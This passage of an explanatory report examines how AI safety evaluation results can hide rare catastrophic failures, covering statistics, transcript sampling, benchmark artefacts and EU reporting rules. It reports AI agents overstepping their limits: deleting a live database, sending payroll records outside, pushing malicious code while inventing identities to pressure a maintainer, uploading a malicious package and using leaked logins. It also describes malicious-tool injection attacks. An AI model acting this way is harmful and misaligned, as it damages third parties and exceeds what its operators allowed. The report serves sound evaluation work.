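| Typical run | 5.00 ± 0.06 (location of a t model, ν fixed at 4 before testing) | 5.00 ± 0.06 |
| Mean | 5.45 ± 0.21 | — |
| Catastrophic failures | 5 in 1,000 runs, or 0.5% (95% interval 0.16% to 1.2%) | — |
| Worst runs | In three runs the agent deleted a live customer database to free disk space. In two it emailed payroll records to an outside address. All five scored 95, and the next-worst run scored 11. | — |
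| Runs read | The five failures, the two other runs with weights below 0.3, and 100 of the rest chosen at random. No grading errors, no undecided runs. | — |
| Runs excluded | 12, cut off by a server outage. None contained a failure before the cut-off. | — |
| Conditions | Version and settings of the system, its tools, and the evaluation code. Ordinary requests, no attackers, no monitoring. "Catastrophic" meant a score of 80 or more, a threshold set before testing. | — |

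The ± in the right-hand column describes only how precisely the evaluator knows the typical score. Someone who sees only that column will probably conclude that harm stays close to 5 and that the ± covers the risk. An operator using it to plan a million uses would expect no catastrophes, while the interval in the full report allows for 1,600 to 11,600. More testing would make the short report look even better. With 10,000 runs it would read 5.00 ± 0.02, even though the data would contain about 50 catastrophes.

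The full report can also miss failures. If an evaluator reads 100 ordinary-looking runs and finds nothing wrong, the grader could still have missed as many as 27 failures among the rest, at 95% confidence. The upper limit of 1.2% therefore applies only to failures that the grader records, and the evaluator should say so or scan all the transcripts.

The conditions need more detail than most evaluators would think to give. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) studied Agent Security Bench, which tests whether an agent will use a malicious tool that an attacker has added to its tool list. Listing the tools in alphabetical instead of reverse alphabetical order raised the number of successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 118 to 193 out of 400. All the attackers' tools had names beginning with a capital letter, which the software sorts first, and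 some models favour the tools at the top of a list. Few reports would mention the sorting order, so publishing the evaluation code helps.

### Questions to ask about a published score

A reader who has only the score can ask the evaluator six questions. No single answer is conclusive, because every alarming answer also has innocent explanations.

What is the plain mean? In the example it exceeds the t location by 0.45, a gap that could come from a few catastrophes or from many minor slips. The mean's standard error helps to distinguish the two. Multiplying 0.21 by the square root of 1,000 gives the standard deviation s, about 6.65. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of runs that lie D or more points above the mean is at most

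s² / (s² + D²),

whatever the shape of the distribution. A score of 95 is 89.55 points above the mean, so the limit is 0.55%, and at most five of the 1,000 runs can have scored that high. If the report had given a mean of 5.00 ± 0.06, the limit would have been 0.05%, or less than one run, and the reader could have ruled out any recorded catastrophe in the data. A t location of 5.00 ± 0.06 rules out nothing of the kind. The calculation works only if the standard error is the ordinary one, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs.

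The reader needs to know the value of ν and whether the evaluator fixed or estimated it. A low estimate is a reason to ask for transcripts, although it can have innocent causes such as crashed tools. A fixed value of 4 is conventional and gives no information about the runs. Choosing ν after seeing the results, or using different values for two systems in the same comparison, is more worrying. In all these cases, the reader can calculate the largest share of failures that the fit could absorb, which is 1/(ν + 1).

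A reader judging someone else's score can ask which runs had the smallest weights. Five weights near 0.002, with the next smallest at 0.26, suggest that those five runs involve a separate kind of event. It may be a catastrophe, a crash, a grading mistake or an exceptionally good run, and only the transcripts can show which. An evaluator who cannot match the weights to transcripts has probably not examined those runs. If the statistical model gave each scenario its own expected score, a scenario that fails every time gets full weight, so the absence of small weights is only mildly reassuring.

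The evaluator can use the individual scores, which the reader may not have, to check whether the conclusion changes without reweighting. A reversed ranking, as with systems A and B, is alarming, but a few grading errors may have distorted the mean. The evaluator can test this by correcting the verified errors and fitting both models again. If all five scores of 95 had been mistakes on harmless runs, correcting them would lower the mean to about 5.00, matching the t location. A large gap between the mean and the t location that remains after the corrections comes from the runs themselves.

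If the share of runs that the evaluator dropped or scored without a valid result is larger than the observed failure rate, that is alarming, because those runs could contain more failures than the evaluator counted. An outage that affected every system equally is less worrying than the cases Bounite and Iklassov describe. In four runs of the benchmark, the server rejected all 400 requests because of a formatting problem, and the benchmark reported that 0% of attacks had succeeded. The same problem partly affected a defence that puts markers around the user's task. With the defence, the server rejected up to 71 of 400 requests to the model Mistral-Nemo-12B, and the benchmark counted each rejection as a failed attack. The published attack success rates would have been 30.0% with the defence and 30.5% without it, so the defence appeared to have almost no effect. Among the 320 cases that reached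 the model every time, attacks succeeded in 35.6% with the defence and 30.3% without it. Bounite and Iklassov propose a third verdict, "inconclusive", and want evaluators to print its share beside every success rate.

Does the score record the harm in question? The same benchmark counts an agent that does nothing as safe. A warning placed around the task lowered the success rate of attacks on Mistral-Nemo-12B by about 26 percentage points, but in 76 of the 110 attacks that it stopped, the agent never used a tool. Part of the improvement was real, because the attack success rate also fell from 32.8% to 11.9% among the cases in which the agent still acted. It is alarming if the evaluator can't say what the grader checked, or if the grader checked only whether the agent finished its task. If the evaluator measured the harm in a separate test, the reader needs that result too.

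### Rates and incidents in published reports

AISI's report on its cybersecurity tests gives both a count and a description of the unsanctioned actions. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The report also gives the number of runs for each main model, so a reader can calculate an exact 95% interval of 10% to 36% for Claude Mythos 5's rate of 21%.

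That interval is too narrow because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI had also allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The runs show that the behaviour is possible and was not a one-off under those conditions, but the rate cannot be applied to the versions that the public uses, as AISI also warns.

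Anthropic's reports on its own incidents give more detail about single runs but a less certain rate. One report describes how Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic published the whole transcript, so outsiders can check this account. The rate is harder to use because no published denominator fits all four incidents. The count in Anthropic's July report missed one run, and the wider search that followed covered a lot of unrelated material.

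A report can also give a grader's rate alongside what people found when they read the transcripts. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as research assistants. An AI grader flagged a small share of runs as sabotage, but when people read some of the flagged transcripts, they found only false alarms. A reader who saw only the grader's rates would believe that these models occasionally sabotage research, when the researchers had confirmed no case and had left some flags unchecked.

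In these tests, a second AI model plays the user and can rewind the conversation to try another approach, so one run can have several endings. Souly and colleagues distinguish three ways of scoring a run, which are to count only the last ending, count a failure in any ending, or average over all endings. If a model misbehaves in one of four endings and the last one is clean, the run scores 0, 1 or 0.25 respectively. For catastrophic failures, counting any ending is the safest, although it makes the tested model look worse the more often the second model rewinds. Souly and colleagues also report that GPT-5 never mentioned that it might be in a test. They add that they could not read its reasoning, and without that note readers would probably take the zero as a property of the model.

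Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives much less detail in its section on content safety. It lists results from some automated evaluations as percentage-point changes from an earlier model, which show how the average moved but not its level. If a rate of policy violations falls by half a point, it may have gone from 0.6% to 0.1% or from 20.5% to 20.0%. The average could also improve while a rare and severe kind of violation became more common. A reader can't answer any of the six questions from such a list, so it is weak evidence about whether the model is safe.

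### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for sample transcripts. It sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

Each signatory must write a Model Report before putting such a model on the market. Under Measure 7.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks and explain how the signatory ran and scored the evaluations. It must also contain "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation". If particular trajectories (records of whole runs) "materially inform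 the understanding of a systemic risk", the report must include them too. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can ask for more random samples. The measure does not require signatories to report each run's score.

In the worked example, five random samples would include at least one of the five failures only about 2.5% of the time. The AI Office would need about 450 of the 1,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. The random samples are useful for judging the task and the grader. The failures would reach the AI Office through the requirement on particular trajectories, but only if the developer knew about them, and a developer who had looked only at the t location would not.

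The Code also requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but it lets them use a label such as "moderate" instead of numbers. According to the copy of the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers send the full report to the AI Office and publish a summary if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary only has to describe the results at a high level, so an outside reader may still have to ask all six questions.

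### What fuller reports cost

A vivid transcript can make a failure seem more typical than it is. In one of Bounite and Iklassov's cases, Llama-3.1-8B played a psychological counsellor whose list of tools included a malicious one. The attack failed in one run and succeeded in another that differed only in the random seed, which changed the order of the tools. Changing the seed altered 59 of the 400 verdicts. A report that described only one of the two runs would have given a misleading impression of the model.

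Readers can also trust a transcript's explanations too much. In July, Anthropic said that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It based this on the models' written reasoning, and later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. When its researchers showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 each tool result from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning after only 1% of its actions. An evaluator can help readers avoid reading too much into transcripts by printing the count next to every incident, describing an ordinary run alongside the worst ones, and keeping what the system did separate from why it may have done it.

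Several numbers are also harder to compare than one. Suppose system A fails once in 1,000 runs and system B fails ten times in 1,000. If both systems were equally likely to fail, 11 failures would split ten to one or more unevenly only about 1% of the time, so the runs are evidence that B fails more often. But the 95% intervals for their failure rates overlap (0.003% to 0.56% for A and 0.48% to 1.8% for B), so many readers would conclude that the test could not separate the two systems. A report that compares systems should therefore test the difference directly instead of leaving readers to compare intervals.

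A developer who reports a table of results can also put the most flattering figure in the headline, and two evaluators can define a catastrophe differently. Evaluators can prevent some of this by stating before the test which number they will use for each decision. For example, they could use the upper limit on the failure rate to decide whether to release a system, and the t location to choose between two systems that both pass that test.
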